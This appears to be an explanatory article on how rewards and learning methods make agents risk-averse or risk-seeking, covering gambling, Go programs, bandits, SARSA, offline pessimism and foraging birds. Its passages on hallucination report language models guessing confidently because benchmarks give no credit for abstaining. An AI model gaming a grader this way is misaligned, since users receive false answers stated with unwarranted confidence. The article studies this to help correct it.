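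Discounting can reverse the choice when the odds are good. With a 0.6 chance of winning each bet and γ = 0.99, betting one unit at a time still succeeds almost every time, but the reward comes so late that it is worth only about 0.10 at the start, compared with 0.6 for staking everything.

The gambler's attitude to risk also depends on the size of the bet. Suppose the gambler has 50 units, wins each ordinary bet with probability 0.4, and is offered a single fair coin flip before play begins. Wang and colleagues' formula, which allows fractional stakes, gives a 0.4 chance of reaching the goal without the flip. A fair flip for all 50 units would raise this to 0.5, a flip for 25 would leave it at 0.4, and a flip for 12.5 would lower it to 0.376. The gambler should therefore accept the first offer, be indifferent to the second and refuse the third.

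### Playing safe when ahead

A simpler rule applies when the agent makes one choice and then adds up the result. If the final total is roughly normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, then

P(total reaches the target) = Φ((m − target)/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a target of 100 and a mean of 90, raising s from 5 to 20 raises the chance of success from 2% to 31%. With a mean of 110, the same change lowers it from 98% to 69%. An agent that expects to fall short should want more variability, and one that expects to succeed should want less. The energy budget rule for foragers has the same logic.

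Game programs show both tendencies. DeepMind rewarded AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, for winning, regardless of margin. AlphaGo became known for giving up points when ahead and winning narrowly. In the one game it lost to Lee, it made a series of strange and damaging moves after it fell behind.

Suppose a program that is ahead can make a quiet move that always wins by half a point, or an ambitious one that wins by 20 points 95% of the time and otherwise loses by 5. The ambitious move averages 18.75 points, but a program rewarded only for winning should make the quiet one. If it's behind and quiet play would certainly lose by half a point, it should choose any move with a small chance of winning, even one that usually loses by 40. Against a strong opponent, that chance may depend on a mistake no expert would make, which is why such moves look wild.

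KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019, also receives a smaller reward for its score. This reward levels off as the margin grows. It discourages careless play in games that are already decided, without making a large win worth much extra risk.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that a language model playing Minesweeper gambled late in the game. The model had 12 turns to uncover every safe square, and uncovering a mine ended the game. When they rewarded only a cleared board, running out of turns was as bad as hitting a mine, and the model hit far more mines in the second half of the game. They then gave a reward of 0.5 for reaching the last turn without hitting a mine. The share of games that ended on a mine fell from 17.0% to 6.0%.

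The share of boards cleared also rose, from 67.4% to 77.4%. The incentive to gamble can't explain this, because a model that had already learned to clear as many boards as possible couldn't have cleared more when given a reward for something else. So at least some of the original errors must have come from imperfect learning. Arora and colleagues suggest that the extra reward steered the model towards safer positions, from which it could finish more easily.

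### When a language model should guess

Question answering has the same structure with a single step. Suppose a language model scores 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −p for a wrong answer. If its answer is right with probability q, answering has an expected score of q − p(1 − q). This is better than abstaining when

q > p/(1 + p)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. Penalties of 3 and 9 raise the threshold to 75% and 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess. In that case, the model loses nothing for a mistake because of the grading rule rather than a budget.

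Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models state falsehoods with confidence in large part because tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined were graded this way, and developers choose and tune models to do well on such tests. They also trace errors to the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They argue that grading helps explain why these errors survive later training.

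OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never abstained, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher. If a correct answer scores 1 and an abstention scores 0, any penalty above about 0.04 for a wrong answer reverses the ranking. With a penalty of 1, o4-mini averages −0.51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −0.04, so both would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

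In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether models guess less when told how wrong answers affect their score. They used SimpleQA and four models that were then among the strongest, and described the rule as partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty. At a threshold of 50%, telling the models the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they all scored below zero, so they were still answering too often.

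*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result for a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters. With no stated threshold, the model tended to abstain when its confidence was below about 67.5%, which would be the right policy if the penalty for a mistake were about 2.1 times the reward for a right answer. When the prompt stated a threshold, the model gave its own confidence too much weight and answered too readily when its confidence was above 50%.

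### Training with a reward for abstaining

A rule stated in a prompt changes behaviour only for that prompt, while training can change how a model usually behaves. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with two reward schemes. One gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The other gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so its threshold for answering was 50%. The table shows averages over four question sets for Llama 3.1 8B, which could not look anything up.

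| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| +1 right, −1 otherwise | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| +1 right, 0 abstain, −1 wrong | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The learning method compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one response abstains and another is wrong, the two-level reward gives both −1, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. If a third response is right, the abstention scores below the average and abstaining becomes less likely. With the three-level reward, an abstention scores above the average when all the other responses are wrong and below it when enough of them are right.

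The trained model still guessed too much on hard questions. On MuSiQue, which requires several steps of reasoning, it got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong under the three-level reward, so it would have scored higher by never answering.

Raising the reward for abstaining should make a model more cautious. Arora and colleagues trained one small model with five levels of this reward, from 0 to 0.8, and added an instruction to each problem about how careful to be. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, switching from the boldest instruction to the most careful one cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%. Right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points, so nearly all the answers the model stopped giving were wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the size of the reward controls this trade-off, and that moderate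 rewards cut errors without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

The obvious way to train with such a reward often failed. If a beginner solves 10% of problems and abstaining earns 0.4, abstaining is the better choice, so the learner abstains more and more and stops practising. Arora and colleagues saw this in a maze task where the agent could walk to an easy safe square instead of the goal. The agent soon went to the safe square every time when the reward there was 0.3 or more, but almost stopped going there when it was 0.1.

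Their remedy was to maximise a different quantity. If a is the reward for abstaining, the learner maximises

(1 − a) log P(right) + a log(1 − P(wrong))

The logarithm falls steeply as the chance of being right approaches zero, so the learner always has a reason to keep trying. This also changes which behaviour is best. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability q when it tries, and can only decide how often to try. If q is at least a, it should always try, as under the ordinary reward. If q is lower, never trying is best under the ordinary reward, but under the new objective it is best to try with probability (1 − a)/(1 − q). With a = 0.8 and q = 0.1, that is 22% of the time. The new objective therefore encourages some long shots, though the best behaviour under it never produces wrong answers more than 1 − a of the time.

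The model can also state its confidence and let the user choose the threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward for this by averaging over many thresholds. For example, at threshold t, a right answer might score 1 − t, a wrong one −t, and abstaining 0. If the model states a confidence of s, its answer counts only at thresholds below s. If its true chance of being right is q, its expected score averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is qs − s²/2. This is highest when s = q, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right.

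All these rewards assume that the model can distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with several versions of an abstention reward and could not establish a consistent improvement. Each run used only 504 questions, so this is weak evidence that longer training would also fail. They had more success when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector to judge its answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector released answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's confidence released answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those were wrong. On a second set of questions, however, the selector scored worse than a system that always abstained.

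### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Some developers let a model try a problem several times and count only the best result. This favours options whose results vary from one attempt to the next, because a bad attempt does not lower the score if another one goes well.

Suppose option A always earns 5, and option B earns 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. A has the higher mean, 5 against 4. But if only the better of two attempts counts, choosing B twice averages 6.4, while choosing A twice earns 5. Choosing each option once averages 7. If both attempts must come from the same random policy, the best policy chooses B about 77% of the time and averages 6.54. That policy would average only 4.23 on a single attempt, less than the 5 that A guarantees.

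For tasks with right and wrong answers, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability s, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

A higher s is better for any single problem, whatever k is, but a larger k shifts effort from easy problems to hard ones. With k = 4, raising s from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.25 to pass@k, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds less than 0.002.

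Several groups now train language models directly on pass@k. Arora and colleagues point out that maximising the logarithm of the chance of success is equivalent to training on every pass@k at once, with weight 1/k on each. Their Minesweeper model was trained on this objective when only cleared boards counted. Since they did not report a version trained on the ordinary chance of clearing a board, their results don't show how much the extra weight on hard boards affected the model's gambling.

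Best-of-many scoring also encourages an agent to vary its choices when it isn't sure which one is right. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) builds a method called ReMax on this idea. In one of its examples, exactly one of two options gives a reward of 1, and the agent is 75% confident that it is the second. With one attempt, the agent should always choose the second option. With two attempts, always choosing the second option still succeeds only 75% of the time, because repeating a choice gives the same result. The best random policy chooses the second option 75% of the time on each attempt and succeeds 81% of the time.

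In this example, the agent doesn't know how good the options are, whereas option B in the earlier example had known odds and random payoffs. ReMax takes the maximum over uncertain estimates of average return. Once the agent knows which option has the highest average, it should choose that option every time, no matter how many retries count. Scoring the best of several random payoffs would keep favouring variable options even after that.

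Nishimori and colleagues tested ReMax on four simplified Atari games. Without a bonus for exploring, it outperformed versions of a standard method that had one. It did best when the number of attempts counted was set to about 1.2 to 1.4, since the mathematics allows fractional values. On Craftax, a large survival game, ReMax reached 11.87% of the maximum reward, compared with 11.85% for the best version of the standard method with a bonus and 9.31% without one. ReMax's small incentive to try different things was therefore about as useful as an explicit bonus, and counting more attempts made the results worse.

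### Clipped rewards

Designers sometimes limit the size of each reward to keep learning stable. In its 2015 work on Atari games, DeepMind turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative reward into −1. This let it use the same training parameters for games with very different scores, but it also changed which risks were worth taking.

An agent whose rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1 will choose a sure gain of 1 point over a 10% chance of 50 points, because clipping reduces the gamble's average gain from 5 points to 0.1. It will also choose a 10% chance of losing 50 points over a sure loss of 1, because clipping reduces the gamble's average loss from 5 points to 0.1. The agent looks risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses, although it is only maximising its average clipped reward.

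Clipping each step's reward differs from clipping the return. A cap of 1 per step reduces a single ten-point reward to 1 but leaves ten one-point rewards unchanged. An agent may therefore pass up a large reward to collect many small ones, even when there is no uncertainty. Clipping also caps the loss at each step, and unlike limited liability, this cap applies however much the agent has left.

### Gains that compound

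Some gains multiply what the agent already has instead of adding to it. Suppose a coin flip multiplies the money staked by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average multiplier is 1.05, so an agent that maximises expected final wealth should stake everything on every flip. But one head and one tail together multiply its wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so an agent that does this typically loses about 5% per flip.

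The table shows the results of 100 flips for an agent that starts with 1 and stakes a fixed share of its wealth each time.

| Share staked on each flip | Mean final wealth | Median final wealth | Chance of ending ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 131.5 | 0.005 | 14% |
| A quarter | 3.46 | 1.86 | 69% |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0% |

If its reward is money, the agent that stakes everything is right about the average, because an enormous gain in a few runs outweighs near-total losses in most of the others. A designer who cares about the typical run needs a different reward.

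A common choice is the change in the logarithm of wealth. Over an episode, these changes add up to log(final wealth/starting wealth), so the agent maximises the expected logarithm of its final wealth. Doubling its money then adds as much reward as halving it takes away. If the agent stakes a share f on each flip, the expected reward per flip is

½ log(1 + 0.5f) + ½ log(1 − 0.4f)

This is highest at f = 0.25 and falls below zero when f exceeds 0.5. The best share doesn't depend on the agent's wealth or the number of flips left, so the agent has no reason to bet a larger share after a loss or near a deadline. The agent is risk-neutral about log wealth, which makes it risk-averse about wealth.

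A logarithmic reward also makes ruin infinitely bad, because log(0) is minus infinity. The agent would never bet all its money if it could lose it all, however good the odds. In practice, designers have to set a minimum wealth or add a small constant before taking the logarithm, and that number determines how strongly the agent avoids ruin. Sinha and colleagues note a related effect when only one of several outcomes can happen. A risk-averse agent spreads its money across them, while a risk-seeking agent bets on a single outcome.

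The average of 131.5 would also be very hard to learn from experience, because more than half of it comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which happen about once in 62,000 runs. A learner that tried the all-in strategy 1,000 times would probably never see such a run, and would estimate that the strategy loses money on average.

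## Risk attitudes that come from the learning process

An agent can also favour safe options or gambles when the best policy would not. It may have stopped testing an option too soon, accounted for its own random exploration, reacted more strongly to bad surprises than to good ones, or lowered its value estimates for actions that its data doesn't cover.

### Bad luck that goes uncorrected

Suppose option A always pays 0 and option B pays 1 or −1 with equal probability, so both average zero. A learner chooses B as long as its average payoff from B so far is at least zero. Once that average falls below zero, the learner switches to A permanently, because it gets no new results from B that could raise the average. Only 25% of such learners are still choosing B after 10 rounds, 8% after 100 and 2.5% after 1,000.

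Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided even cold ones. They offered it as another explanation for why people and organisations seem risk-averse and slow to change. March's 1996 simulations had already shown that learners who avoid options with poor past results can become risk-averse or risk-seeking. *Adaptive learning and risk taking* (2007) showed that a risk-neutral learner may come to prefer a sure payment to a symmetric gamble with the same mean, even if it follows an optimal learning policy.

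The effect can also make a learner reject a better option. If B wins 60% of the time, it earns 0.2 per round on average. By the gambler's ruin formula with a budget of 1, two thirds of learners will still eventually give up on B and take A from then on. The table shows the effect of making them try B a certain number of times before they can choose freely.

| Compulsory trials of B | Share of learners that end up with A for good |
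|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 20 | 29% |
| 100 | 3.5% |

A learner can underrate an option without abandoning it, just by sampling it less after a bad start. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero. This happens because ten more samples shrink an early average of 1 to about 0.17 on average, while one more sample shrinks an early average of −1 only to about −0.67. The bias is proportional to the standard deviation, so the learner underrates the most variable options most. The bias reverses if the learner takes more samples after a bad start than after a good one.

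Updating beliefs by Bayes's rule doesn't remove the effect entirely. Denrell proved that learners who do this have correct beliefs on average across learners. But if they take more samples when their first impression is good, and both the payoffs and the prior beliefs are normally distributed, most of them still end up with a belief below the average. A smaller number of learners with larger overestimates balance them out.

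Early luck can also make a learner look risk-seeking for a while. If B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.95 and −30 otherwise, its average reward is −0.55, but about 60% of learners have no loss in their first ten tries. This mistake tends to correct itself, because a learner that overrates B keeps choosing it and eventually gets the loss.

### Exploration may not be enough

A common remedy is to keep testing every option at random. With probability 1 − ε, the ε-greedy rule picks the option with the best average so far, and otherwise it picks any option at random. Haupt and Narayanan (2022) proved in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* that if ε falls to zero slowly enough that the learner never stops exploring, the probability that it chooses the sure option when faced with A and B still approaches 1.

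This happens because the learner chooses B almost every round while B looks better than A, so B's average changes quickly. Once B looks worse, the learner tries it only occasionally, and a poor average can last a very long time. The same thing happens if ε stays fixed. Treating the running total from B as a continuous random walk gives a 19% chance that B looks better at any given late round when ε is 0.1, and a 7% chance when ε is 0.01.

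When B is better, an ε-greedy learner with slowly falling ε eventually learns this. But in a simulation where A gave a reward of 0 and B gave rewards anywhere from −1 to 1.2, Haupt and Narayanan found that the learner kept preferring A for a long time. They point out that this could matter for lending. A lender that turns down applicants with variable credit histories never finds out which of them would have repaid.

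They also proved that two corrections restore risk neutrality. One adds a bonus to options the learner has rarely tried, as UCB does. The other gives more weight to results from options the learner was unlikely to choose, by dividing each payoff by the square root of the probability of that choice. The second correction works only with two options and enough exploration. Dividing by the probability itself removes the bias from the estimate but makes the learner risk-seeking.

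A similar bias affects other methods. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) ran four common bandit algorithms, including Thompson sampling, on five options and found that the sample averages often underestimated several options at once.

### Sparrows and early luck

*The role of beginner's luck in learning to prefer risky patches* (Ilan, Katsnelson and colleagues, 2013) describes what looks like the hot stove effect in house sparrows. The birds searched for millet seeds in wells of coloured sand. Yellow sand always hid one seed, while green sand hid about 80 seeds with probability 0.1 and otherwise none, so green sand yielded about eight times as many seeds on average.

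Some sparrows learned to prefer green wells, but others developed a significant preference for yellow ones. Ilan and colleagues traced the difference to each bird's luck while searching. A bird that tries ten green wells has a 35% chance of finding nothing, and if it then switches to yellow, it may never learn that green wells can hold larger finds. Because the sparrows fed in a group, birds that preferred yellow could still get some of the larger finds by joining birds that preferred green.

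Evolution doesn't necessarily remove this kind of caution. In 2002, Yael Niv and colleagues used simulated evolution to find good learning rules for bumblebees collecting nectar. The resulting bees were risk-averse, even when they evolved in a world where each flower's reward was fixed.

### Exploring beside a cliff

The hot stove effect comes from too little exploration, but exploration can also make a learner cautious. The standard example is the cliff-walking task in Sutton and Barto's textbook. An agent crosses a grid of four rows and twelve columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, but stepping onto one of the cliff squares gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start without ending the episode. There is no discounting.

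The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, while a route along the top row takes 17. During training the agent follows the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1, so it picks a random move 10% of the time. A quarter of those random moves are steps down, which gives it a 2.5% chance of falling at each square on the edge.

Sutton and Barto compared two learning methods. Both estimate Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s, but they use different targets:

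SARSA: target = r + Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning: target = r + max Q(s′, a)

In SARSA, a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, which may be random. Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions, as though the agent will choose the best one from then on. Therefore, only SARSA's estimates for the edge include the chance of stepping off by accident.

Q-learning learns the route along the edge, while SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. An agent that never explores does better along the edge, with a return of −13 against −17 for the top row. With ε = 0.1, however, the edge route averages about −50 per episode and the top row about −22. Q-learning therefore collects less reward during training, even though it learns the better final policy.

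SARSA's detour is the right kind of choice for a risk-neutral agent that will keep making random moves, even though it resembles risk aversion. It becomes too cautious only when exploration stops. The route along the edge becomes the best one once ε is a little below 1%, and both methods can learn it if ε falls gradually to zero. A fall doesn't end the episode, so the detour isn't an attempt to avoid termination either.

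SARSA is sometimes less safe than Q-learning. *Optimal Transport-Guided Safety in Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added an explicit risk penalty to SARSA and tested it on grids with dangerous areas. In one low-uncertainty test, the penalized version had 35% fewer failures than ordinary SARSA and 30% fewer than Q-learning, so ordinary SARSA failed slightly more often than Q-learning.

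Caution during exploration can also stop a risk-averse agent from finding the safe route it would prefer. In a maze from *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a guard occasionally appears on the short path to the goal, at a high cost to the agent. The long path was the right choice for the risk-averse agent, but it overestimated that path's cost and took neither. An agent with the same aversion to risk but more optimistic exploration learned to take the long path, so the first agent's failure to reach the goal came from the learning process rather than the objective.

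### Unequal learning rates

Most learners adjust their estimates by the same fraction of every surprise, good or bad. Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier proposed in 2002 that a learner could instead treat them unequally. If v is the current estimate, x is the new result and α is the learning rate, the rule, as Delétang and colleagues state it, is

v ← v + α(1 − κ)(x − v) if x is at least v

v ← v + α(1 + κ)(x − v) if x is below v

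The parameter κ lies between −1 and 1. A positive κ makes the learner risk-averse and a negative κ makes it risk-seeking.

Suppose a gamble pays H or L with equal probability, where H is larger. The estimate settles where the average upward and downward adjustments cancel out:

(1 − κ)(H − v) = (1 + κ)(v − L)

v = (H + L)/2 − κ(H − L)/2

A gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability has a mean of 5. With κ = 0.5, the estimate settles at 2.5, as though the chance of winning were 25%, so the learner prefers a sure 3 to the gamble. With κ = −0.5, the estimate settles at 7.5, so the learner prefers the gamble to a sure 7.

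More experience brings the estimate closer to 2.5, not to 5. A smaller learning rate α makes the estimate fluctuate less but doesn't change where it settles. Compulsory trials can correct the hot stove effect, but not the bias from unequal learning rates.

The penalty also depends on whether the learner receives rewards separately or as a total. Suppose it plays the 0-or-10 gamble twice, with κ = 0.5 and no discounting. If it updates after each gamble, it values the pair at 5. If it receives only the total, which is 0, 10 or 20, it values the pair at about 6.7. The mean total is 10 in both cases. A designer can therefore make such a learner more cautious by splitting one reward across several steps, without changing the distribution of returns.

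Mihatsch and Neuneier's penalty is proportional to the size of the gamble, so the same learner values a gamble between 0 and 100 at 25. Under exponential utility, the penalty for normally distributed payoffs grows with the variance instead, and Delétang and colleagues designed their rule to match that penalty. Their learner weights good and bad surprises almost equally when they are small and very differently when they are large. In their tests, the rule settled on the correct value for normally distributed payoffs, but not for payoffs spread evenly over a range.

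### Staying close to the data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try anything new. This makes it dangerous to pick the action with the highest estimated value, which is the usual approach. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that an action missing from the data may have a high estimate simply because of its random starting value, which no experience will correct.

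Many offline methods therefore subtract a penalty from the value of actions that are rare in the data. Suppose the penalty is 4/√n, where n is the number of times an action appears. An action that averaged 5 over 100 tries is then worth 4.6, and an action that returned 8 on its only try is worth 4, so the learner chooses the first. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this keeps the agent out of thinly covered regions even when their true value may be high. The penalty differs from an aversion to variance, because a gamble with thousands of recorded results keeps almost its full average value.

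In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that this pessimism can keep a simulated robot upright even when its reward gives it no reason to stay up. They trained offline learners on recordings of the one-legged Hopper and a two-legged walker, replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards' negatives. The table shows how many steps the robots lasted on average, out of a maximum of 1,000, with ATAC, a strongly pessimistic method.

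| Recorded data | Policy in the data | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random actions | 22 | 79 | 567 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| Hopper, medium skill | 457 | 808 | 840 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Hopper, mixed skill | 197 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 905 | 909 | 910 |
| Walker, medium skill | 840 | 977 | 990 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |

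This happens partly because of how people collect the data. A recording stops when the robot falls, so long recordings come from robots that stayed up. A pessimistic learner assigns low values to situations the data doesn't cover and accounts for outcomes many steps ahead, so it avoids movements that lead to the point where a recording breaks off. Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises whatever reward it receives, subject to staying within the data. If the reward is zero everywhere, the learner only has to stay within the data.

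This explains why Li and colleagues removed the final fall from the data for all the wrong rewards. If a fall stays in the data as a termination, it is certain that no reward follows, so the learner has no uncertainty to avoid. With zero reward everywhere, falling would then be as good as hopping. Removing the falls from the random-action data also raises the hopper's average with the true reward from 79 steps to 567, so 567 is the fair baseline for the wrong rewards. The 714 steps with zero reward aren't clearly better, because the estimates are noisy.

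On the mixed data, a second pessimistic method trained on negated rewards kept the hopper upright for all 1,000 steps but scored only 31, on a scale where an expert scores 100. That score corresponds to a return of about 990, which is roughly what the survival bonus of 1 per step adds up to, so the hopper must have been almost standing still rather than hopping forward.

The wrong-reward learners also had some indirect help from the true reward, because Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for each method and kept the one with the best true score. A designer without any measure of success couldn't choose settings this way, and so might get worse results from pessimism.

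### Where the survival instinct fails

The effect weakens or disappears when the data doesn't separate success from failure. Every recording of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose episodes don't end when it falls, lasts 1,000 steps. On most of that data, learners with wrong rewards did no better than a policy that copied the recorded actions. Diverse data can also weaken the effect by showing the learner many ways to keep going, including bad ones.

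The learning method matters too. Trained on medium-skill data, CQL, another popular offline method, kept the walker up for an average of 991 steps with the true reward but only 105 with zero reward. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) had already found, in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, that constant or zero rewards worked as well as the true ones on many offline benchmarks. Li and colleagues suggest that researchers also train on wrong rewards as a check, because a method may score well on such data even if it uses reward poorly.

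The same pessimism can encourage a robot to finish a task. Li and colleagues recorded robot arms pressing buttons, opening drawers and doing other jobs. They treated success as a final state where the arm could stay forever, and cut off unsuccessful attempts after 500 steps. The random and negated rewards were never negative, so by the reasoning about survival bonuses, the arm should have delayed finishing. Two strongly pessimistic methods still generally matched or beat copying the recorded behavior, because the completed task was the only state where a pessimistic learner would never run out of data.

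A designer can use this by removing unsafe behaviour from the data before training. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated safety tasks, using ordinary offline methods with no other safety measures. One of these methods, ATAC, stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, while the best specialised safety method for each task did so on seven. But on the four tasks that involved moving in a circle, ATAC's costs were about three to six times the limit. Harmful patterns in the data can persist in the same way, and relabelling the rewards may not correct them.

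*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that pessimism lets a learner compete with any policy that the data covers well, even if the data covers other policies badly. The learner needs good examples of the behaviour the designer wants, but not examples of every possible mistake.

### Telling a by-product from an incentive

Changes in training affect the causes differently. In the table, "exact solution" means the policy with the highest ordinary expected return under the true probabilities.

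| Cause of the behaviour | More data | Less exploration | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive in the task | Behaviour remains | Behaviour remains | Has the same behaviour |
| Hot stove effect | Fades if the learner keeps testing every option | Usually gets worse | Doesn't have it |
| SARSA's allowance for random moves | Remains | Fades | Doesn't have it |
| Unequal learning rates | Remains | Remains | Doesn't have it |
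| Pessimism about unseen actions | Fades if the data covers those actions | Makes no difference with fixed data | Doesn't have it |

More data helps only if it covers the options the learner hasn't tried enough. A greedy learner that has stopped choosing B can run for another million rounds without learning anything about it. The experimenter has to make the learner try B, or supply results from someone who did. Similarly, thousands more recordings of the same routes won't change an offline learner's estimates for routes that aren't in its data.

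An agent's preference for safety can also become apparent only after it has more data. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), a simulated car could take a 91-step shortcut through a hazardous area or a 136-step detour. The shortcut had a 13.5% chance of a crash but a slightly higher expected return, 169.4 against 164. A risk-neutral agent took the shortcut however much data it had, which was correct given its objective of maximizing expected return.

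A second agent had a risk-averse objective but trusted its estimate of the crash rate. It also took the shortcut when it had 67 or fewer observations of the hazard, but took the detour when it had 167 or more. The chance of a crash was 1.2% per square, so 67 observations would contain less than one crash on average. An experimenter who tested this agent only on small amounts of data would have mistaken it for a risk-neutral one. A third agent, which allowed for crash rates worse than its estimate, took the detour at every level of data.

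The effect of reducing exploration is easiest to interpret if the agent keeps learning. Switching off SARSA's random moves after training leaves it on its long route, because its estimates still include the accidents those moves caused. It drops the detour only after retraining with little or no exploration and getting enough experience of the edge to correct those estimates.

When a task is small enough to solve exactly, the exact solution is the clearest way to tell whether a risk attitude comes from the rewards or from the learning process. The robot in the 4×3 grid that pushed against a wall to avoid the −1 exit was following an exact solution, so its caution came from the rewards. Solving the cliff task exactly gives the 13-step route, so SARSA's longer route must come from how it learns. If the calculation includes the 10% of moves that are random, it also favours keeping away from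 the edge, so exploration is the cause.

Most tasks that interest designers are too large to solve this way. Li and colleagues' test with wrong rewards is a practical substitute. If an agent trained on zero or random rewards behaves like one trained on the true rewards, the reward can't be the only explanation for the behaviour. If the behaviour changes, the reward has some effect, but the experimenter still has to find out whether the agent is responding to it correctly.

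## Why a starving animal should gamble, and how its problem matches a learner's

Behavioural ecologists usually assume that an animal knows the odds of each food source, calculate exactly which choices would give it the most offspring, and compare those choices with what real animals do. Their best-known result concerns a small bird in winter that must eat enough during the day to survive the night.

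### The energy budget rule

Before 1980, foraging models often assumed that animals maximise their average intake. In *Foraging Theory*, Stephens (1990) compares two food sources that both yield an average of 10 joules a minute, but with standard deviations of 10 and 1,000. A model based on averages gives no reason to prefer either source, but a real animal would hardly be indifferent. Stephens had derived a rule for such choices in 1981 from a bird's chance of surviving the night.

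Suppose the bird's reserves at dusk are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the bird survives if they reach R. Then

P(survival) = 1 − Φ(z), where z = (R − μ)/σ

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Survival becomes more likely as z falls, so the bird should choose the option with the lowest z. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, show the effect of variability by differentiating z with respect to σ, which gives (μ − R)/σ². This is negative when the mean falls short of R, so more variability helps. It is positive when the mean exceeds R, so more variability hurts.

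If R = 10 and mean intake is 9, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 3 lifts the chance of survival from 16% to 37%. At a mean of 11, the same change cuts it from 84% to 63%. This is the energy budget rule: the bird should take the steadier food if its average intake covers its needs, and the more variable food if it doesn't.

The formula also covers options with different means. A hungry bird should prefer a source with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3, which gives a 25% chance of survival, to one with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1. A well-fed bird should prefer a mean of 11 with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an 84% chance, to a mean of 12 with a standard deviation of 3, which gives 75%.

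The hungry bird gambles with food to make death less likely. *The two faces of risk* (Autzen, 2023) uses this case to separate two meanings of risk. The bird is risk-seeking if risk means spread in outcomes, and risk-averse if it means the chance of harm. In reinforcement learning terms, the bird seeks variance and avoids termination.

### Choosing again before dusk

Stephens's derivation assumes that the bird picks one option and keeps to it all day. McNamara and Houston (1992), in *Risk-Sensitive Foraging*, review models in which the bird can switch whenever it likes. If both options have the same average gain, the bird should keep track of

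projected reserves = current reserves + average gain per hour × hours left

The bird should take the steady option while this projection is above R and the variable option while it is below. A bird that gambles and wins can then protect its gains by switching to the steady option. In the table, the bird's reserves follow a continuous random walk, with R = 10 and the same two standard deviations as before.

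| Projected reserves at the start of the day | Steady all day | Variable all day | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16% | 37% | 55% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 11 | 84% | 63% | 92% |

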